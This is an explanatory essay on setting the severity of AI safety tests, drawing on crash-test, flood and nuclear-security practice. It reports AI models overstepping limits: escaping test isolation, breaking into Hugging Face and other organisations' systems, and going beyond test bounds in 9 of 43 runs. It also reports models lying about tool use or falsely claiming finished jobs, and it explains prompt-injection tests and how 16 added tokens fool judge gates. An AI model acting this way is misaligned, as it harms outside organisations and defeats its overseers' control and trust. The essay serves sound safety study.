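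OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of improvement if both models faced the same requests under the same conditions. But the result isn't comparable to Anthropic's finding that prompt injections succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time. The harms, attacks and counting methods all differ, and a refusal rate alone doesn't show how well the model would resist an attacker who kept trying.

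### What a severity label would have to state

A crash test report can describe much of a test's severity in one line that gives the speed, the barrier, the dummies and the limits. An AI test report would need a longer label. A label for the coding test of Fable 5.1 might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | The agent obeys instructions hidden in material it reads |
| System | Fable 5.1 with extended reasoning on; Opus 4.8 answers some blocked requests |
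| Safeguards | Misuse filters on; results with and without detectors for hidden instructions |
| Attacker | Automated; trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models |
| Attempts | 200 per scenario |
| What counts as a break | At least one success in a scenario |
| Result without detectors | 31 of 40 scenarios; 9.26% of attempts |
| Result with detectors | 18 of 40 scenarios; 2.05% of attempts |

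The label would be more useful if it included results at several numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10 and 100, to show how quickly protection weakens with repeated attempts. For human attackers, it should also list their experience, hours and access to the system. A capability test's label would need to cover elicitation, tools, and limits on time or tokens, and a propensity test's label would need to describe the pressure on the model. Testers could report all of this without publishing the attacks.

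Someone would also have to check the entries. Gray Swan discovered that some earlier runs labeled "without thinking" had left the models' extended reasoning on because a default setting had changed. The label also needs the exact model version, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced replacements for the 5.1 models only about two months after their card.

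The hardest entry to write may be the definition of a break. SecurityWeek reported that when a researcher shared what appeared to be harmful outputs from Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some hadn't come from the model and the rest contained only general information from public sources. Whether the remaining outputs were failures depends on whether the test forbids any answer on a dangerous subject or only answers that would help someone cause harm. A tester who decides this after seeing the outputs can make the same test look easy or hard.

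## Setting severity from records of ordinary AI use

A severity label describes how hard a test was, but not how hard it should have been. Crash records helped settle that for cars by showing roughly how many people crash at each speed and how many of them suffer severe injuries. An AI equivalent would have to record how often each kind of conversation happens, how often the system fails in it, and how much harm the failures do. No public agency samples AI conversations the way NHTSA samples crashes. The companies that run the systems hold most of the data and publish some of it.

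### What companies publish about use

Anthropic uses a system called Clio to study how people use Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues introduced it in *Clio* (2024). An AI model summarizes each conversation and the system groups similar ones, so analysts can study millions of conversations without reading them. Willison, a software developer, noted that Clio is designed to remove any group with fewer than 1,000 users to protect privacy. A failure that affected 200 people would involve too few users to form its own group.

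Anthropic also publishes an Economic Index, which tracks the work people do with Claude. It covered a million conversations from one week in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) switched to collecting its sample every day, which should make it easier to see how use changes when a new model comes out. The index is a good record of exposure, but it doesn't measure harm.

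In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm more directly, searching 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for signs that Claude could distort users' beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over their personal decisions. The most common severe problem, a potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The researchers measured potential harm because a conversation rarely shows what the user did next.

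OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) has the best public figures for ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is about 1.2 million people a week. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages.

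Such rare conversations are hard to count. Suppose one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 99% of those but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. In a million messages, it would flag 99 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so an uncorrected count would be about 11 times the true number. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease and warns that its estimates may change significantly.

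### Replaying real conversations

A company can check the predictions from its hard tests against real traffic. On OpenAI's test of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the share of unacceptable responses fell from 50% to 3% after an update, a drop of 94%. OpenAI estimated a drop of about 80% in real traffic. On the suicide and self-harm test, the drop was 61%, compared with an estimated 65% in real traffic. Both tests correctly indicated an improvement, but the emotional reliance test overstated its size.

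OpenAI has also built tests directly from ChatGPT conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) analyzed about 1.3 million of them from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models in the GPT-5 series. To forecast how a new model would behave, the researchers took conversations with an older one, cut each off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the new model's release, the researchers graded its real replies the same way and compared the rates.

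Replay was better than hard prompts at predicting whether a problem would grow or shrink. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.1, failures on its hard prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. In real use they fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies, and replay would have predicted a fall from 26 to 14. Replay correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 kinds of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the hard prompts did so for 7.

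The forecasts of the rates themselves were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that it would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The worst error was for cases where the model used the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, which OpenAI may be able to fix.

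Replay also covers only part of ChatGPT's use. The researchers left out business customers, conversations with file attachments, temporary chats and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Someone with a sensitive problem may well choose a temporary chat, so the missing conversations could be riskier than the ones included.

Outsiders can try a version of this with WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 of them with five newer OpenAI models. For three GPT-5 models, the predicted rates were on average within a factor of about three of the real ones. That is surprisingly accurate, given that the conversations were so old and two thirds of them had at most two user messages.

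### Reports of harm

Incident records start with harm that has already happened. The public AI Incident Database relies heavily on news reports. Laws in California and the European Union require developers of the most capable models to report certain serious incidents to the authorities.

These records can show testers a kind of failure that nobody had thought to test, and how badly it can end. But they don't show how risky a situation is, because they leave out the times it ended well. A hundred reported incidents could come from 10,000 conversations or from 10 billion. NHTSA can calculate risk because its sample includes crashes in which nobody was hurt.

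Incident records also miss harm that nobody complains about. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, judgments or actions, so a company that relied on complaints would probably undercount this kind of harm.

### Adjusting benchmark scores for exposure

Most safety tests don't use exposure data. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes and failures. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those justify their levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 mostly rely on their designers' judgment or a language model's labels,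 or give no reason. Crash researchers, by contrast, have used the same scale, the Abbreviated Injury Scale, for decades.

Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a benchmark's failure rate by an estimate of how common the situation is:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

They tried this on an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, using WildChat to estimate how common each kind of request is.

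| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of queries | Requests not refused, per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | about 11,500 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | about 1,200 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | about 70 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | about 11 |

The refusal rates for sexual content and violence are only about four percentage points apart, but the model would answer almost ten times as many sexual requests as violent ones because people make sexual requests much more often. The calculation counts every answer as a failure and assumes that ordinary requests are as hard to handle as the benchmark's. If the benchmark's prompts are harder, the last column is too high.

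The number of people who use a product matters in the same way. In a trial benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. But they estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as great, largely because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. These are rough estimates based on exposure to inadequate responses, not on observed harm.

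The formula also leaves out how bad each failure is. A thousand explicit stories may do less damage than one answer that encourages a suicide, so a developer who set priorities by the table's last column could easily fix the wrong problem first.

### Ten million conversations a day

Suppose people have 10 million conversations a day with a chatbot. Nearly all are ordinary, a few are difficult and a tiny number are extreme. The figures below are invented.

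| Kind of conversation | Share | Conversations a day | Failure rate | Failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 9,900,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.9 |
| Difficult | 0.99% | 99,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.9 |
| Extreme | 0.01% | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 |

The chatbot is 10,000 times as likely to fail in an extreme conversation as in an ordinary one, but each kind of conversation produces about ten failures a day. Testing only extreme conversations would therefore let the developer fix at most a third of the failures. If those fixes also raised the failure rate in ordinary conversations from one to two in a million, the total number of failures would hardly change. Car tests involve the same trade-off, since a small added risk in common crashes can cancel a large safety gain in rare ones.

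A developer needs separate tests for ordinary, difficult and extreme conversations, with the results weighted by how common each kind is. A single test drawn at random from real use would include too few of the harder conversations. Out of 1,000, 990 would be ordinary, about ten would be difficult and probably none would be extreme.

The answer also depends on how much harm each failure does. If a failure in an extreme conversation is ten times as harmful as a failure elsewhere, extreme conversations account for about 83% of the harm instead of a third, and a test that concentrates on them looks much more sensible. It therefore matters that so few benchmarks justify their levels of harm.

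### What a perfect score can rule out

A system can pass every trial in a test and still have a failure rate above zero. If it fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np) when p is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives np = ln 20, or about 3. So after n trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence.

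| Conversations tested without a failure | Highest rate the result allows | Failures a day in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

An AI model could therefore get a perfect score on a 1,000-prompt benchmark and still fail 30,000 times a day, even if the prompts represent ordinary use. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that even a million replayed conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million.

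In the invented example, it would take 300 extreme conversations, 30,000 difficult ones or 3 million ordinary ones, all without a failure, to show that the system fails no more often than the table assumes. The system would have to fail considerably less often than that to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate in ordinary conversations were exactly one in a million, it would complete 3 million of them without a failure only 5% of the time.

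NHTSA deals with rare events by sampling severe crashes more heavily and then weighting the results. A developer with a budget of 100,000 test conversations could do the same, using 10,000 extreme, 50,000 difficult and 40,000 ordinary ones. It could expect about 100 failures in the extreme conversations, enough for a good estimate of their failure rate, and five in the difficult ones, enough for a rough estimate. It would almost certainly see none in the ordinary ones. That result would still be consistent with up to about 740 failures a day in ordinary conversations, 75 times the true number, so the conversations that seem safest would account for most of the remaining uncertainty.

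The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that the grader detects every failure. If a tester generates 100,000 conversations by rewording the same 100 requests, the conversations are equivalent to far fewer than 100,000 independent trials. If the grader misses half the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

Finance and manufacturing have similar problems with rare events, and AI researchers have adapted some of their methods. One is importance sampling, which Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used to estimate how often a model would give a harmful answer to a particular request. They made an unsafe version of the model by pushing its internal activity toward harmful answers. They then sampled answers from the unsafe version and corrected for how much likelier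 it was to give each one:

estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Here k is the number of answers, and h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Answer x has probability p(x) under the real model and q(x) under the unsafe one.

Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version does so once in five. Suppose also that each harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely under the unsafe version. Out of 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 100 would be harmful. Each counts as 1/2,000, so the estimated rate for the real model is 100 / 2,000 / 500, or one in 10,000. A tester who took 500 answers from the real model instead would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

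In experiments on open models, Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But if the unsafe version fails in different ways from the real model, testers may miss the real model's typical failures and get an estimate that is too low.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained the unsafe version instead and estimated the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of their estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. That is accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk. They have not shown that the method works on models as large as the ones people now use.

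Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use no second model. They let the real model write part of many answers, then sample more continuations of the ones that seem to be heading toward a failure. The best method may also depend on whether overestimating or underestimating the risk is worse. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that an auditor worried about catastrophes may prefer a method that overestimates the risk, while someone who has to deal with false alarms may not.

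All these methods look for rare answers, but a failure can also be rare because few people ask the question that causes it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the chance p that each test query would produce a bad answer, including queries that had not yet produced one. They converted each chance to a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in roughly a straight line as that score rises. They fitted that line to the ten riskiest queries and extended it to predict the score of the riskiest query in a much larger set.

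When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. They also tested forecasts for sets up to 1,000 times as large as the one they started from. Going from 1,000 test queries to 10 million conversations is a 10,000-fold increase, but on a logarithmic scale the line would extend only about a third further than in the largest of those tests.

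These methods can make a test far more informative than the 3/n rule suggests, but they can only quantify kinds of harm that the tester has defined in advance.

### New uses, private data and disputed harm

Old records are a less reliable guide for AI than for cars, because a new AI model can change what people ask it to do, while a new car doesn't usually change where people drive. The problem was fairly small when OpenAI replaced one chat model with a similar one. Williams and colleagues estimated that, given a perfect copy of the real product, using older conversations would have put their GPT-5.4 forecasts off by a factor of no more than about 2.5.

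Agents' failures are harder to predict from past records. Six of the problems that Sheahan and Carroll tracked were closely tied to tool use or longer tasks, such as lying about tool use or falsely claiming to have finished a job. Their prediction errors for those six were about 37 times as large as for the others. Old chats seem to be a reasonable guide to new chats but a poor one to agents, and an even poorer one to people who plan an attack around a new model's abilities. A developer can partly make up for this by measuring again soon after release, though the first users will already have encountered the failures.

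Privacy limits who can check the results. NHTSA can choose its crashes without carmakers' help, but outside researchers can study an AI company's users only if the company lets them. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each choose questions to study in about 250,000 conversations. This was better than no outside access, but Anthropic still controlled the data. It ran the analysis itself, left out business customers and reviewed every result before sharing it.

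People also disagree about what counts as a failure. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists whether ChatGPT's responses to people in distress were acceptable, they agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time, so a small difference between two models could easily depend on who did the grading. Better sampling can't settle whether a response was harmful or how much worse one harm is than another. But a developer could separately publish the number of conversations, the failure rate and the weight it gives to each harm, so that anyone who disagrees with the weights can redo the calculation.

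## Setting severity for attackers and rare disasters

Usage records show how often ordinary users run into a failure, but they are a poor guide to deliberate attacks, because an attacker looks for the conditions in which a system is weakest and keeps returning to them. Suppose ordinary users trigger a flaw in a chatbot once in 10 million conversations. With 10 million conversations a day, the chatbot fails about once a day. If an attacker finds the flaw and uses it 1,000 times in one day, the number of failures that day rises about a thousandfold, although the model hasn't changed.

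Crash records can guide the choice of test severity because drivers don't seek out the speeds at which their cars protect them worst. Attackers look for weaknesses in an AI system's protections, so the attacks it faces depend on where those protections are weak.

Records also can't be used to set severity for disasters that have never happened. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a risk most closely only if, among other things, it is "net new", meaning nobody could cause the same harm at that scale or cost without advanced AI. Such a risk will almost never have a historical record.

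The absence of disasters so far is weak evidence of safety. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, three years without a catastrophe would rule out only rates above about one a year, at 95% confidence. Even that assumes the risk stayed constant while models became much more capable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that older high-risk industries improved gradually by learning from accidents. Some AI harms could be irreversible or global, which would leave little chance to learn from them.

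### Floods and earthquakes

Engineers regularly design for events that nobody has measured. A flood with a return period of T years has a 1/T chance of happening in any one year, so the chance of at least one in n years is

1 − (1 − 1/T)^n

A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of being reached or exceeded in any year, so a house that only such a flood would reach has about a 26% chance of flooding during a 30-year mortgage. Hydrologists estimate how high that flood would be by fitting a curve to the highest flow from each year on record and extending it. Earthquake engineers in the United States have commonly designed for a much rarer event, shaking with a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, or about once in 2,500 years. Seismologists can't measure that shaking directly, so they estimate it from modern records, geological traces of ancient earthquakes and the speed at which faults move.

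Part of this approach would work for AI. Flood engineers decide how much risk to accept, and separately estimate how severe a flood that risk implies. An AI company could likewise publish the yearly chance of catastrophe it is willing to accept. Companies have mostly not done so. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies, and all scored below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate. Many of the companies' thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

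The estimation is harder to copy. Extending a curve beyond the record works only if future events come from the same process as past ones, and climate change already makes flood estimates less reliable for this reason. Jones and colleagues extended a line in much the same way to forecast a chatbot's riskiest queries. Their method can work when future queries resemble the test queries, but an attacker's queries don't have to resemble them at all.

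Nuclear security is a closer match. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the attackers that a power plant must be able to hold off, rather than setting a return period for an armed assault. It calls this description the design basis threat and tests the guards with mock assaults.

### Starting from a threat model

AI developers now set the severity of their most serious tests in a similar way. They write a threat model that describes who might cause the harm, how, and with what resources. They then try to give their testers at least the resources that person would have. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons is an example of this approach.

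| Decision | OpenAI's choice |
|---|---|
| Who causes the harm | A novice with basic technical training in a relevant field |
| What the model would have to add | Meaningful help in making a known weapon, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 |
| Version of the model to test | One that almost never refuses on safety grounds |
| Settings and software | The most capable settings and the best supporting software available |
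| Further training by the tester | Yes, if OpenAI plans to release the model's weights, the numbers that training produces |

These conditions are harsher than a typical novice could create. Few novices could remove a model's refusals, for example. But if one skilled person publishes a way around them, novices can copy it, so it makes sense to test as if the refusals were gone.

To reach the higher "Critical" threshold in biology, a model would have to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process itself with laboratory tools. Testers could learn very little about either ability from a test with novices, so they have to match the severity of each test to the threat.

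OpenAI treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use the same model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules, repeats the principle. It also explains that a low score on some quick automated tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has it. After a high score, OpenAI needs slower evidence, such as expert attacks or outside laboratory studies. Ruling out capabilities this way is in some tension with the lower-bound principle, since a low score rules out less if better elicitation could have raised it.

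The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, has similar terms. Signatories agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation on their most capable models, at least matching what misusers could realistically manage. They also agree to match the elicitation to how they expect people to use the model, including its tools. The Code allows that some misusers may not be able to bring out everything a model can do.

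The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" for each kind of threat. The company runs early warning evaluations with an alert threshold below each level, so that the alert should come before the model reaches that level.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it now publishes long arguments about risk. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes threat models for misaligned AI (models pursuing aims their developer didn't intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The case on misalignment consists of eight main claims, including that models probably can't do much harm covertly and that the threat modeling itself is good enough.

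That last claim matters because testers are unlikely to look for a threat that nobody has written down. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Early airbag tests had a similar gap because they placed no dummy close to the airbag.

### Margins for later progress

Attackers keep getting better tools and methods after an AI model is released, whereas a crash barrier doesn't get harder after a car goes on sale. A test that matches today's attackers may therefore be too mild to represent those who attack the same model a year later.

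Suppose the time needed to break a system's safeguards halves every six months, and a company plans to offer the system for 18 months. An attack that takes 1,000 hours at release would take 125 hours by the end. If the company wants to keep out attackers who have 125 hours, its safeguards must survive 1,000 hours of testing at release. These figures are invented, and real progress is unlikely to be so regular, but the safety margin depends on how long the system will be available. A developer who releases a model's weights can't recall them, so the calculation has no end date.

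The EU Code gives three reasons for a safety margin: the model's capabilities may improve after the assessment, the tests may have missed something, and the safeguards may fail. OpenAI refers only to "appropriate" margins and doesn't give a number. The company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out.

It did so with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. At that level, a model with suitable tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. After more tests, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached this level. It released the model two days later with stronger protections,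 according to *Safety overview* (2026).

The margin gave OpenAI more than three weeks to prepare before it had firm evidence, but it also delayed other work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold and stopped many research jobs until they could meet a tougher security standard. If Astra had turned out to be less capable, much of that delay would have had no benefit.

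OpenAI also said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023. Models were reaching capabilities that had been hypothetical when the company wrote it.

### What an attacker does to a calibrated safeguard

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out how an attacker weakens one kind of safety guarantee and how large a margin would restore it. Its theorem concerns AI agents that use tools, for example to send emails or transfer money. A "gate" checks each action before it happens. A judge, usually another AI model, scores how likely the action is to break a rule, and the gate blocks the action if the score is above a threshold the developer chooses.

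To choose that score, the developer collects examples of rule-breaking actions and checks how many the gate would miss. Nobody has tampered with these examples to fool the judge. Ray uses the following quantities:

- H is the number of actions in a task.
- δ is the highest chance of an unsafe task that the developer will accept.
- ρ is the attacker's budget, such as the number of tokens the attacker can add to the text the judge reads.
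- η̄(ρ) is the most that an attacker with this budget can add to the chance that the gate misses a violation, whatever blocking score the developer chose.

Without an attacker, the developer sets the gate to miss a violation with probability at most δ/H. Even if all H actions were violations, the chances of a miss would add up to no more than δ. With an attacker, the guarantee becomes

chance of an unsafe task ≤ min{1, δ + H × η̄(ρ)}

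For a task with ten actions and an acceptable risk of 5%, the gate may miss 0.5% of violations. If an attacker can raise the miss rate by 20 percentage points, the formula gives 0.05 + 10 × 0.2, or 2.05. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the formula no longer guarantees anything.

The formula gives only an upper limit, so an empty guarantee doesn't mean that the attacker will succeed. But if all ten actions were violations and the gate's errors were independent, the attacker would raise the chance of at least one miss from about 5% to 1 − (1 − 0.205)^10, or about 90%.

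The developer can restore the original guarantee by making the gate stricter, with a target miss rate of

δ/H − η̄(ρ)

If the attacker could add at most 0.1 percentage points, the developer would aim for 0.4% instead of 0.5%, and the 5% limit would hold again. This works only if η̄(ρ) is smaller than δ/H, which is 0.5 percentage points here. It also requires a verified limit on how much any attack within the budget can add. Ordinary attack testing can't supply that limit because it shows only what the attacks tried could do. OpenAI's rule about elicitation reflects the same problem.

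The theorem also requires the rule-breaking examples to resemble the violations that occur in use. It assumes that the attacker stays within the budget and can change what the judge sees but not the action itself. Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee is an average over many tasks and many possible sets of examples, so a particular gate may still be unsafe.

Ray's experiments suggest that the margins can be far too large to correct for. With the blocking score held fixed, adding the same 16 tokens to the text raised the miss rate of eight out of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. The sample had only 35 violations, but increases that large are hard to dismiss.

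A stricter gate also blocks more legitimate actions. With a 10% limit on misses, a gate using the open model Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations but wrongly blocked 78% of harmless requests. With a 5% limit, the gates for all 23 judges had to block everything, partly because the sample was small. Half of 35 violations is too few to certify a 5% miss rate, even if the judge catches every one. In a separate trial with a working agent, a strict gate cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4% of runs, but it also blocked 78% of the agent's actions and reduced the share of tasks completed from 25% to 18%.

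### Worst cases and realistic cases

People disagree about how far beyond a likely attacker a test should go. In worst-case testing, the tester removes the safeguards, uses the best available methods and may assume that the model is hostile. In realistic testing, the tester leaves the product as users will find it and works with the resources of a likely attacker. The results can be very different. For example, the finished model refused to run Anthropic's simulated influence campaigns.

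Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, is a prominent defender of worst-case assumptions. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes the "control evaluations" that his organization develops. Human testers, often with help from AI, work out what a hostile model could do, and the evaluation tests whether the safeguards would stop it. Shlegeris compares this to a bank, which takes precautions against theft by its tellers because a few may be dishonest, and doesn't need to know which ones to do so.

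The main argument for realistic testing is that a company has limited time and can make its product worse by guarding against attacks that nobody would attempt. The EU Code partly reflects this view when it ties elicitation to what misusers could realistically do. Yu and colleagues go further, weighting benchmark failures by how often people make each kind of request. For common harms, where usage records exist, I expect realistic tests to prevent more harm per hour of testing.

 

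In realistic testing, the company may guess too low. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since required closer monitoring when it trains its most capable models, which adds about 20% to the computing needed.

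The same incident shows a risk of worst-case testing. OpenAI had reduced the model's safeguards to measure its full ability in cyberattacks. As the company explained in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody told its models to target Hugging Face, but they got past the controls meant to isolate them.

Anthropic described similar incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cyber tests, again without the usual safeguards. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

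The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately turned on internet access when it tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the limits of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026). The institute no longer allows internet access by default in these tests.

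Better isolation would have prevented some of these incidents, so they support making test sites safer more than making tests milder. This argument is weaker for the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had controls and they failed. A more severe cyber test can put outsiders at risk, whereas a crash laboratory can test at a higher speed without much danger to anyone outside.

Severity should depend on what the developer needs to find out. A worst-case test makes sense for learning whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, since a mistake could be irreversible. A realistic test with a margin is more informative about whether a finished product can withstand its likely attackers. If the developer releases the weights, the two kinds of test are largely the same, because anyone with the skill can then remove the safeguards.

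### When low risk depends on limited ability

For years, AI companies could avoid much of this problem because their models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that companies were implicitly relying on low benchmark scores to justify safety. A model that did badly on a biology quiz was unlikely to be much help with a biological weapon. When OpenAI's o1 was still new, Shlegeris predicted that such arguments would fail within a year. They have clearly failed for cyberattacks, now that Astra has reached OpenAI's Critical level.

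In 2026, the argument that misalignment risk was low still depended heavily on models' limited abilities. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

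METR's review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it assessed the report's argument without testing the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

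If a model is rated low risk because its abilities are limited, that rating may not hold for the next model. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that capabilities could change suddenly with scale. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had already raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

METR had much more access for a November review of another part of the report, on the risk that AI could dangerously speed up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. These judgments are compatible because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. By then, however, Anthropic's best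 task-based tests for this risk had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress.

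## Which people the tests represent

A threat model describes who might cause harm, but testers also have to decide who might suffer it. In a crash test, they do this by choosing a dummy and its seat. The same crash can bruise one person and kill another, so the choice of dummy helps determine how severe the test is.

### From an average man to a small woman

The first dummy in NHTSA's regulations, added in the 1970s, represented a midsize man. Its successor, the male Hybrid III, is about 5 ft 9 in tall and weighs about 172 lb. Engineers call it a 50th percentile dummy because roughly half of men are smaller.

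NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026), a report to Congress, explains that designers scaled the male dummy up to represent a 95th percentile man and down to represent a 5th percentile woman. The small female Hybrid III is about 4 ft 11 in tall and weighs 108 lb, smaller than about 95% of women. Scaling treats a woman's body as a smaller copy of a man's, with the same proportions and materials. The dummy is the right size for a small woman, but its chest and neck may not respond to a crash as hers would.

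In the United States, Standard 208 has required tests with a small female dummy in both front seats since the 2000 airbag rule, which followed the deaths of children and short drivers. But NCAP's frontal crash test puts the small female dummy in the passenger seat and an average-sized male dummy in the driver's seat, so a car's star rating for the driver doesn't depend on how well it protects a female driver.

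### The child in the back seat

In the first NCAP crashes, in 1979, NHTSA also put a dummy the size of a six-year-old in the back seat, with a lap belt but no shoulder belt. Its head injury score averaged 2,711, about two and a half times the driver dummy's average of 1,099. Its readings exceeded the limits by a wide margin in every car.

The films showed the child's upper body folding forward over the belt and its head hitting the front seat, the floor or its own legs. In six tests the belt bunched up and dug into the abdomen. The 1979 score is hard to compare with modern ones because it had no limit on how long a blow could last, but recalculating it over 15 milliseconds still gives an average of 1,943, compared with a modern reference limit of 723 for a child of that age.

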